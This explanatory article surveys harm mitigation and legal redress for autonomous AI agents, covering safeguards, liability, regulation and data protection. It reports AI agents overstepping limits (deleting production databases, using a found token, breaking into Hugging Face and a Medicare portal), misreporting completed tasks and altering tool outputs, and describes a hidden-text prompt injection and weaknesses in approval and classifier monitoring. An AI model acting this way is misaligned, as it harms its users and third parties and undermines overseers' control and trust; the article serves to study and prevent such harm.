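# Harm mitigation and redress for autonomous AI systems

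## What harm, autonomy, mitigation and redress mean

Autonomous AI systems choose and carry out steps towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. They include self-driving cars and the AI agents that companies use to write code, answer customers and place orders. An AI agent uses a language model to plan and act through software tools. Mitigation means measures that make harm from autonomous systems less likely, smaller or easier to reverse. Redress means putting right the harm that still occurs, through remedies such as money, a reversed transaction, a corrected record or an apology. Engineers and security staff do most of the mitigation. Courts, regulators, insurers and complaints desks handle most of the redress, and they often depend on engineers having kept logs and backups.

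### Autonomy and its degrees

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, is a useful starting point for questions of harm. IMDA convened more than twenty lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives, who identified three features of agents that bear on legal liability.

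Three properties of autonomous AI systems affect harm and redress. The first is autonomy in the narrow sense, meaning how far the system runs without human intervention between instruction and outcome. It matters whether the system sets its own steps, and whether a person approves those steps or only the finished result. Less intervention makes it harder to say which human answers for an outcome. The second is planning, the ability to break a goal into smaller tasks, choose among courses of action and try something else when the first attempt fails. A system that plans can also choose a wrong plan. The third is action through tools, such as searching the web, updating a database or running code. An agent can send an email, for example, whereas a chatbot that drafts one leaves the sending to a person. The range of tools largely determines how much damage a malfunction can do.

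These features come in degrees, and a system can have more of one without having more of the others. A car in full self-driving mode doesn't need a driver to watch the road, as a car with lane-keeping assistance does, but it still does little more than steer, accelerate and brake. Engineers have graded such differences for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation.

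A trading program can cause a large loss with almost no human intervention and no planning. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, a cryptocurrency exchange failed to update its security credentials and lost access to outside price data. A trading firm's algorithm then sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Nobody approved the trades as they happened, but the algorithm was deterministic, meaning it followed fixed rules its programmer had written in advance.

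The designer of a computer-use agent, which works a screen, browser and files much as a person would, can choose how autonomous it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent of this kind that is asked to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The paper keeps the model, tools and request fixed and varies only the user's role.

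| User's role | What the agent does with the request | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summaries while the user plans the work | Directs everything |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares out the tasks with the user | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the research and asks for preferences and feedback | Can pause the agent and request changes |
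| Approver | Works alone until it meets a login screen or a consequential step | Grants or refuses approval at those points |
| Observer | Delivers a finished report without asking anything | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator may pose little danger even if it runs unsupervised all day, while one with access to a company's payment system may pose a great deal even if it often stops to ask.

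*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous, which places them below the last row. But users can change how much autonomy an agent has. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the model developer Anthropic, asks by default for approval of every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so many of them had switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work. These figures cover one product, used mostly for software work, up to early 2026, but they show that a product's default setting does not establish how much human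 checking took place when something went wrong.

### The chain from model developer to third party

Several organisations usually stand between the training of a model and the person who suffers harm. The table follows IMDA's working document on who controls what. It leaves out some intermediaries, such as the platforms on which other companies build agents.

| Actor | What it controls | What it cannot control or see |
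|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the underlying model | Training data and methods, safety tests, limits on unsafe output | How customers adapt, prompt and use the model |
| Tool provider: supplies the browser link or database connection | The tool's code, security and access limits | When an agent will call on the tool, and for what purpose |
| System provider: builds the usable product | The agent's design, choice of tools, approval features | How far the deployer relies on it, and the quality of the deployer's data |
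| Deployer: puts the system to work for its own purposes | The use case, permissions, human oversight | Design flaws further up, and failures of other firms' tools |
| User: gives the instructions | Goals, limits, approvals, day-to-day monitoring | The same design flaws and failures |
| Third party: neither supplied nor used the system | Very little, beyond challenging the outcome or seeking a remedy | Every decision along the chain |

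One company can hold several of these roles, as when a model developer sells its own agent to the public. Where the roles are separate, the developer has the most power over the model's basic behaviour but the least knowledge of its actual use. Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into a single session. It also could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered went through, or whether a person reviewed them later. A developer can at least cut off a customer if it serves its model over the internet, but not if it has released the model for download.

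Third parties know the least about who may be responsible for a harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, points out that people do not always know they are dealing with an agent, and so may not know whom to hold responsible. When agents hand tasks to other agents, more parties could be responsible. Some third parties have had no dealings with anyone in the chain, such as the strangers in IMDA's hypothetical whose files leak when an assistant hacks a cloud host.

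### Kinds of harm, and why the law treats them differently

Bodily injury and property damage are the familiar harms, and an autonomous vehicle that misjudges a junction can cause both. An agent with access to a company's systems can also destroy data. IMDA cites a coding agent that deleted a firm's production database despite safeguards. Financial loss can occur without physical damage, as it did in the *Quoine* trades. An agent can violate privacy by exposing or passing on personal information. Harm also includes unfair treatment, such as when a screening system rejects a job applicant because of age or race.

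Diffuse social harm has no single identifiable victim. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among AI's systemic risks its effects on the labour market and on people's ability to decide for themselves. Interface gives misinformation as another example.

Courts find some of these harms much easier to compensate than others, and the difference has little to do with severity. A broken leg comes with a date, a medical record and a bill, whereas someone whose medical history is exposed may have no financial loss to show. Financial loss also tends to spread further than physical damage. If an agent takes a payment service offline for an afternoon, the service loses fees, shops lose sales and the shops' suppliers lose orders, with no natural point at which claims should end. Many legal systems therefore restrict claims for pure economic loss, which is lost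 money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Diffuse harm is also hard to compensate because it may become visible only over years and across a population, by which time no individual can easily connect her share of it to one system.

The European Union's revised law on defective products, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), draws the line in roughly this place. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. The directive's recitals call for full compensation for material losses from death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, and they count medically certified psychological damage as injury. Pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. The rejected job applicant therefore could not bring a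 claim under the directive for the discrimination or the salary she never earned. Other laws may still protect her, since the directive leaves room for national claims based on contract or fault.

Human rights standards define harm more broadly. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, says an adverse impact occurs whenever an act or omission removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy their rights. Under that definition, loss of privacy and unequal treatment are harms even without financial loss.

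### Mitigation, redress and the forms of remedy

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should prevent or mitigate potential harm and remedy harm that has occurred. OHCHR's guide to the principles uses "mitigation" in two senses. Mitigating a risk means making harm less likely. Mitigating an impact means reducing the extent of harm, even after it has begun, and any harm that remains should be remedied.

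Denying an agent permission to delete a shop's customer records is mitigation, and so is an alarm that stops it halfway through deleting them. A nightly backup is also mitigation, but it helps only after the deletion, when the provider gives redress by restoring the records. Without a backup, the shop can hope for money but not for the return of its records. When a company cannot address every harm at once, the Guiding Principles give priority to the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy.

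It is uncertain how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through customers' tools appeared irreversible, such as sending an email. This is somewhat encouraging, but Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and the figure doesn't account for how serious their consequences were. Redress is necessary regardless, because even a company with the best policies may cause harm that it did not foresee or could not prevent, according to the commentary to the Guiding Principles.

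Compensation is one form of redress among several. The Guiding Principles also name apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, punitive sanctions and guarantees that the harm will not recur, and OHCHR's guide groups the substantive forms under five headings:

- Restitution returns people to their original situation, for instance by giving back property or a job.
- Compensation pays for harm that money can measure, including physical and mental harm and lost earnings.
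- Rehabilitation supplies medical or psychological care, or legal and social services.
- Satisfaction covers ending a continuing abuse, admitting the facts, apologising, restoring a reputation and punishing the wrongdoer.
- Guarantees of non-repetition include court orders and changes to company practice.

The right mix of remedies depends on the injury. If an agent wrongly reports a customer to her bank for fraud, a payment alone leaves the accusation on file. She needs the bank to correct the record and reopen the account, and she may care more about an admission of error than about the money. A fine might satisfy her sense of justice, but it would ordinarily go to the state. OHCHR judges an outcome by whether it is adequate, effective and prompt, and says in its guide that those who provide a remedy should consult the people affected about what would count as one.

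### Contract, tort and regulation

A contract is a legally enforceable agreement that lets the parties divide risks before anything happens. IMDA's group imagined a company whose AI agents buy goods while staff review the purchases only once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within that week. Ordinarily, only the parties can enforce a contract, so it does not protect third parties. A stronger party can also use the terms to shift risk onto a weaker one.

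Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, so a victim can sue a company she never had an agreement with. The most common tort is negligence, which makes a defendant liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom they owed that care. The victim normally has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss.

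Regulation imposes duties that a public authority can enforce before anyone suffers harm. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, requires authorisation before a self-driving vehicle goes on the road. Interface found no comparable scheme for AI agents in 2025. A regulator may be able to halt a dangerous product or fine its maker, but a victim who wants compensation often has to bring a separate claim.

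### Aims that compete

IMDA's group agreed on four considerations for deciding when liability should arise. Compensation restores victims, as far as money can, to their position before the harm. Deterrence gives companies a reason to take care. Accountability places the burden on whoever took on an obligation or was at fault. Innovation is a reason to limit liability, because overly burdensome rules can keep useful systems off the market.

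No arrangement serves all four aims equally well. A fund could pay every victim within a month, but if all companies contribute the same amount, careless ones have no more reason to improve than careful ones. Requiring victims to prove fault ties payment to blame, but members of the IMDA group expected such proof to be slow and costly, and some thought it close to impossible where the failure lay in how a model had learned from its data. Relieving users of liability because they have little control can tempt them to deploy agents carelessly, so Interface would have both users and developers bear some liability. Interface found little conclusive data on whether stricter liability discourages innovation. Some scholars expect it to deter smaller firms, but it might equally increase investment in safety research.

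The aims diverge most when every company in the chain took reasonable care but the agent still did something nobody foresaw. It is then unclear who should be held accountable, and there is little carelessness to deter, but the victim's loss is as large as if someone had been reckless.

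## Safeguards that limit what a system can do

The companies that build and deploy an agent can limit in advance how much harm its mistakes can do, even if nobody can foresee every mistake. Most of the tools for this are older than AI, including access rights, spending caps, sign-offs, backups and off-switches. Courts may later consider which safeguards a company chose when deciding whether it took reasonable care.

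Suppose a chain of cafés uses an agent to restock its kitchens. The agent misreads an inventory figure and prepares an order for 4,000 kilograms of coffee when the cafés need 400. At €15 a kilogram, the order would cost €60,000 instead of €6,000. Seven safeguards might keep that order from causing a serious loss.

### One order and seven safeguards

Permissions determine which tools, data and accounts an agent can use. The cafés' agent needs to read stock levels and order from approved suppliers. It doesn't need to change a supplier's bank details or delete sales records, and without permission it can't do either by mistake. Permissions won't stop the coffee order, though, because the agent's job includes ordering coffee. They also fail when an agent has more access than its task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an engineer at the company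 who wanted read-only access to billing data, but Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Very narrow permissions can also cause problems. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had no tool for deleting a confidential email and disabled its whole email program instead.

Isolation limits how far a mistake can spread. Engineers run the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with few or no connections to other systems, so that a faulty script cannot reach the payroll. The cafés could let their agent practise on a copy of the purchasing system, where a wrong order does no harm. But a real order has to leave the sandbox, and isolation cannot help with actions meant to affect the outside world. It also fails if working passwords or live connections remain inside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*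 describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since engineers must configure each new capability. That may be one reason they are uncommon. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 and found sandboxing or similar isolation for nine. It did not test the products, so it may have missed safeguards that companies don't publish.

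A spending limit of €10,000 per order would stop the coffee order but not ten mistaken orders of €6,000 each, so the cafés also need a daily limit. Rate limits restrict the number of actions in a given time, which matters because an agent can repeat an error much faster than a person can notice it. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are small groups of running programs. A cap on how many pods one command may touch would contain that kind of mistake. Limits fail when staff set them too high to matter, or so low that they block the Christmas order and someone switches them off. They also do little when a single action, such as deleting a database, can cause all the damage.

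Human approval can catch errors that a fixed limit cannot. A manager who has to sign every order above €5,000 knows roughly how much coffee the cafés sell, so she may see at once that 4,000 kilograms is absurd. But if she is busy, she may sign the order without checking it.

Staged execution gives people time to change their minds. The purchasing system could hold each order until six in the evening before sending it to the supplier, and let anyone in the office cancel it until then. Software companies do the same with a "soft delete", which hides data for a day or two before erasing it. The delay helps only if someone checks during it. Some actions have effects that no later correction can undo. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a change that triggers further obligations, such as a contract or sale. Once the supplier has accepted the order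 and begun roasting, the cafés may have to pay.

Monitoring compares the agent's actions with its normal behavior, so a tenfold jump in an order should set off an alarm. Because the action has usually begun by then, monitoring tends to reduce harm rather than prevent it. Frequent false alarms weaken it, and so does reliance on the agent's own account of its work. Shapira and colleagues let twenty researchers probe a group of agents for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites a worse case, in which investigators from the evaluation group METR found after a security breach that agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The cafés' monitor should therefore read the purchasing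 system directly and keep its logs where the agent cannot edit them. In the Index, 12 of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit.

Shutting down an agent prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. It can stop an agent from ordering ten times too much milk, but it does not recall coffee already ordered. A shutdown can also leave work half done, for example when the agent has cancelled an old delivery but not yet booked the new one, so engineers have to define a safe state in which to stop. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. They found none for four others, which also run without supervision. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, and a manager may hesitate to do either over a single unusual order.

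### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, which lets customers build software by describing it, deleted a live production database. Its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, said publicly that he had told the agent to make no further changes. But his instruction was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete data. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

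An AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. The agent, made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test copy where mistakes should not affect the live system. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that one request to Railway, the firm's hosting company, deleted the database and the backups attached to it.

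In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, including both staging and production, so separating the two gave no protection. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design did not make the right choice obvious.

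Reversibility failed for a different reason. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume, but only if they had deleted it through the website. When an agent or script sent the same command through the company's API, the interface for software, Railway erased the volume immediately and without a confirmation step. Another customer had discovered this before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that the recovery window applies only to the website.

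Railway recovered PocketOS's data. It then extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups, which had appeared unavailable after the deletion. Abdelwahab, writing for a company defending its product, partly blames the agent for bypassing existing protections. Railway's fix is more persuasive than that argument, because an undo period is most reliable in the last system that carries out a command, where it applies regardless of who or what sent the command.

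The customers in both cases got their data back, so reversibility (or luck with backups) limited the harm more than permissions did. But PocketOS's customers run their reservations and payments on its software, and restoring a database does not recover the working time a rental firm lost.

### Whether people check what they approve

Human approval is the safeguard that companies and lawmakers mention most. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so that rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

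Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment, and people may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the drop in refusals over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

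Users are more selective about plans than about individual requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. Plans are rare and concern something the user cares about, whereas requests to run commands are frequent and look much alike. Many users stop answering such requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. Experienced users rely more on automatic approval, which fits this pattern, though Anthropic cautioned that part of the difference may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences as they get to know the product.

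In August 2026 Anthropic stopped making manual approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, now reviews commands in place of the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

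Other companies' agents ask for approval at very different points. In the Index, some coding agents asked before they edited files or ran commands, while several browser agents asked only at risky steps such as logins and payments. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, went ahead without asking. HubSpot's agents asked by default, but those triggered by an event, such as a change in a customer's record, could run without approval.

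It is sensible for a system to ask for human approval less often and about more important things. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, did this when it assigned its internal IT requests to an agent. Dayos scored every type of request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
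|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the employee confirms; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections, changes to accounting categories | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to live software, security settings | Nothing |

Dayos treats everything in the first row as fully reversible. That is doubtful for access requests, because people still know what they read after their access is withdrawn. IMDA gives no error rates for the scheme, but it recommends that any company relying on approval track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. Tracking both can help identify reviewers who approve everything within a second without checking it.

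### How much protection layers add

Each of these safeguards misses something, and companies usually answer that they have several. Suppose the cafés test 1,000 mistaken orders. The spending limit misses 20% of them, the manager misses 50% and the monitor misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply:

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 10 orders that get past all three.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more or less likely. In general, the chance that all three miss is

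P(limit misses) × P(manager misses, given that the limit missed) × P(monitor misses, given that both missed).

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 orders involve a supplier whose price list is wrong by a factor of ten. The spending limit, the manager's screen and the monitor all take their prices from that list, so a €60,000 order appears as €6,000 in all three, and all three safeguards miss these 50 orders. If the overall miss rates stay the same, the limit misses 150 of the other 950 orders, the manager 450 and the monitor 50. If those remaining failures are independent, about four more orders get through (950 × 150/950 × 450/950 × 50/950 ≈ 3.7). The total is 54 rather than 10, although no single safeguard performs worse than before. In the worst case, the other two safeguards also miss every order the monitor misses, and 100 get through.

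Anthropic ran its classifier on the same dangerous commands that it had shown to the testers, so its results can be used to check whether the two stopped commands independently of each other. The company reports the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the remaining counts can be found by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
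| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. If these misses were independent, both would have missed 9.5% of the commands, or about 100. Both actually missed 110. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, rather than the expected 16 or so, which removes most of the benefit of having a person as the second check. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both software and people.

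Designers can make shared failures less likely by giving each safeguard different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has read, so a hostile page that misleads the agent cannot directly mislead the classifier. Both still depend on what the user wrote, and a vague instruction such as "clean up" can mislead both. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

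Nearly all the agents in the Index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and Staufer and colleagues warn that a fault in one of these could affect many products at once. If a company uses one model to monitor another from the same family, both may make the same errors. A soft delete is a better backup for a classifier, because deleted data can be restored whatever caused the classifier's mistake, as long as somebody notices in time.

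### How frameworks specify safeguards

Governments and companies have begun to write these measures down, with very different degrees of force.

| Framework | Who it addresses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
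| Microsoft's draft code of conduct | Microsoft's own models | None; a company draft |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that offer the most expensive models | None unless Congress passes it |

Singapore's framework is the most practical for a business like the café chain. IMDA launched it in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA asks deployers to assess an agent by the data it can reach, the actions it can take, whether those actions are reversible and how much freedom it has, and then to set permissions and approval points accordingly. It prefers controls built into the system to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may "forget", as Replit's agent in effect did. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it advises using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything, and attempting forbidden actions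 before launch to see whether the restrictions hold. Compliance is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Deployers must set specific thresholds themselves, such as the payment size above which a person must approve.

The EU's AI Act turns similar ideas into legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, removing risks through design where it can and controlling those that remain. The system must withstand errors and faults, if necessary with backups or fail-safe plans. It must also allow effective human oversight.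 The people overseeing it need to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily), and be able to overrule it or bring it to a safe stop. The ability to overrule a system does not guarantee effective oversight. In Anthropic's experiment, every tester could have refused the dangerous command, but most approved it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even if they had been in force, a coding agent that maintains a car-rental database would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the Act's safeguards would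 not have applied to PocketOS's agent.

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft meant to guide the behaviour of the company's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft places human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. A model that reliably followed such a code would have stopped and asked when it lacked a credential, instead of using one it had found. But training only makes an action less likely, whereas withholding the permission prevents it. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training.

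The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals with the last safeguard in the sequence. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* page lists the bill as in committee.

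After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to take any of these actions. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking the Secretary would not suspend the order. The bill sets a maximum penalty of $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. News reports differ on the penalties. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives a maximum of $20 million per violation.

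The bill counts unintended conduct as a serious incident if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, which is unlikely to happen at a café or car-rental firm. It also counts a "loss-of-control scenario", with no minimum damage, and this includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover a deleted database. The Secretary would be unlikely to shut down a major model over one, because the order would affect every business that depends on the model. Under the bill, the Secretary must weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and a company under an order must warn its users where practicable. An order could still cut off a café chain's agent within hours, even if that agent had worked perfectly, so the chain would need staff who can order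 supplies without it.

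## Protecting personal data and compensating for its misuse

An agent can harm people simply by reading private information and passing it on. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most uses of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Britain has kept a similar law. Both give people rights over their data and let them claim compensation when an organisation harms them by using it unlawfully.

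### Why agents need so much data

Suppose the café chain gives its purchasing manager an assistant that reads her mail and books her travel. She asks it to arrange a visit to a coffee roaster in Lisbon. Her mailbox contains the roaster's invitation and a message from a colleague who can't join the trip because she is having chemotherapy. The colleague never agreed to let software read that message and probably doesn't know that the assistant exists.

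Ordinary booking software needs a name, a date and a passport number. The assistant needs much broader access, because nobody can say in advance which message will matter. It combines the mail with the manager's calendar and what it finds online, and it may send parts of this to a model provider, an airline and a hotel. It may also retain information about the colleague's illness long after the trip. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), discusses this. Activity logs are a second, less visible memory. If one language model serves several of a company's processes, its logs can bring together information on people who appear in any of them.

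On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises several global technology companies on behalf of the EU, drew attention to the situation of people like the colleague. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), several companies had planned to train their models on private messages that their agents extracted, but have now committed not to. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR. The commitments cover only training, so an assistant may still read the colleague's message while it books a trip.

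### Applying the rules to the travel assistant

Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse it for incompatible ones. The purpose should be specific, such as "booking business travel", because one like "helping staff work better" would cover almost anything. The UK regulator, the ICO, lists overly broad purposes among the new risks of AI agents, since companies may be tempted to define purposes broadly enough to fit open-ended tasks. If the assistant saves the news of the colleague's illness and uses it to plan next month's shifts, the chain is using the message for something other than travel.

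Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires. The assistant could search only for messages from the roaster, the airline and the hotel, and check when the manager is free without seeing what her appointments are for. AEPD gives the example of an agent that must find out whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading every name. But a search narrow enough to exclude the chemotherapy message might also miss the message that the roaster's assistant sends from a private address to move the meeting.

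The GDPR also requires data protection by design, which means building such limits into the system. The chain could keep the travel assistant's memory separate from that of other tasks and give it an expiry date. AEPD warns that a shared memory could make a password given for one purpose available for another. It also warns that an agent might accept terms or give consent on a user's behalf to get into a website, so the chain should block that too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between the data an agent may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Under that approach, permission to open the mailbox would not include permission to draw conclusions about anyone's health.

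An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing likely to create a high risk for people. In the assessment, the organisation describes the processing, judges whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. An assistant for one manager might not need an assessment, but an assistant with access to every employee's mailbox very probably would. The chain should do the assessment before connecting any mailbox, because it might conclude that staff can forward the relevant messages instead.

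Security is harder for an agent that reads mail from strangers. Someone could hide an instruction in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the manager's correspondence. As a minimum, AEPD recommends a "Rule of 2", under which an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive information and the power to act. The travel assistant has all three. The manager could confirm every outgoing message but might still approve a harmful one, as Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands shown to them. It would be safer to let the assistant fill in forms on approved booking sites and give it no means of sending mail.

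### Who is responsible for data nobody asked for

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. AEPD treats an agent as a means that the controller has chosen, and determines each outside service's role by what it does with the data. The table applies that approach to the Lisbon trip.

| Outside party | What it does | Its role |
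|---|---|---|
| Timetable website | Answers a query it cannot link to anyone | None under data protection law |
| Model provider | Processes the manager's messages to plan the trip | Processor for the café chain |
| The same provider, if it trains its own models on the messages | Uses the data for its own purposes | Controller of the training |
| Airline or hotel | Uses the traveller's details to supply its own service | Separate controller |

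Suppose the assistant, while looking for someone to replace the colleague, opens a personnel folder and copies the staff's home addresses without being told to. The chain might argue that it never decided to collect them. The law on human staff gives that argument some support, because an employee who takes data for his own purposes can become the controller of that data. But an agent is not a legal person, so it cannot take on a controller's duties. If the chain were not responsible, the data would often have no controller.

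Regulators have rejected that outcome. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the ICO's view that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". The AEPD reasons that the controller contributed to whatever the agent accessed, at least by choosing to use an agent. Neither position binds a court. The ICO's report sets out early thinking and, as Inside Privacy notes, is not formal guidance. A court might also hold the provider jointly responsible if the provider's design largely determined what the agent collected.

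The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, appears to have issued no guidelines specifically on agents. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, concerns data that companies collect for training. It leaves the roles of the organisations involved to case-by-case analysis. It also recommends precise collection criteria and filters before collection begins, which would also suit an agent that reads a user's mailbox.

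The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so it usually does not cover someone who uses an assistant to plan her own holiday, but the company supplying the assistant is not exempt. AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a guide for users, nevertheless warns that authorising an agent does not entitle them to use other people's information freely.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending and lacked the safeguards usual in public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government released to parliament.

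| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency running the portal, keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
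| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses it in New York |

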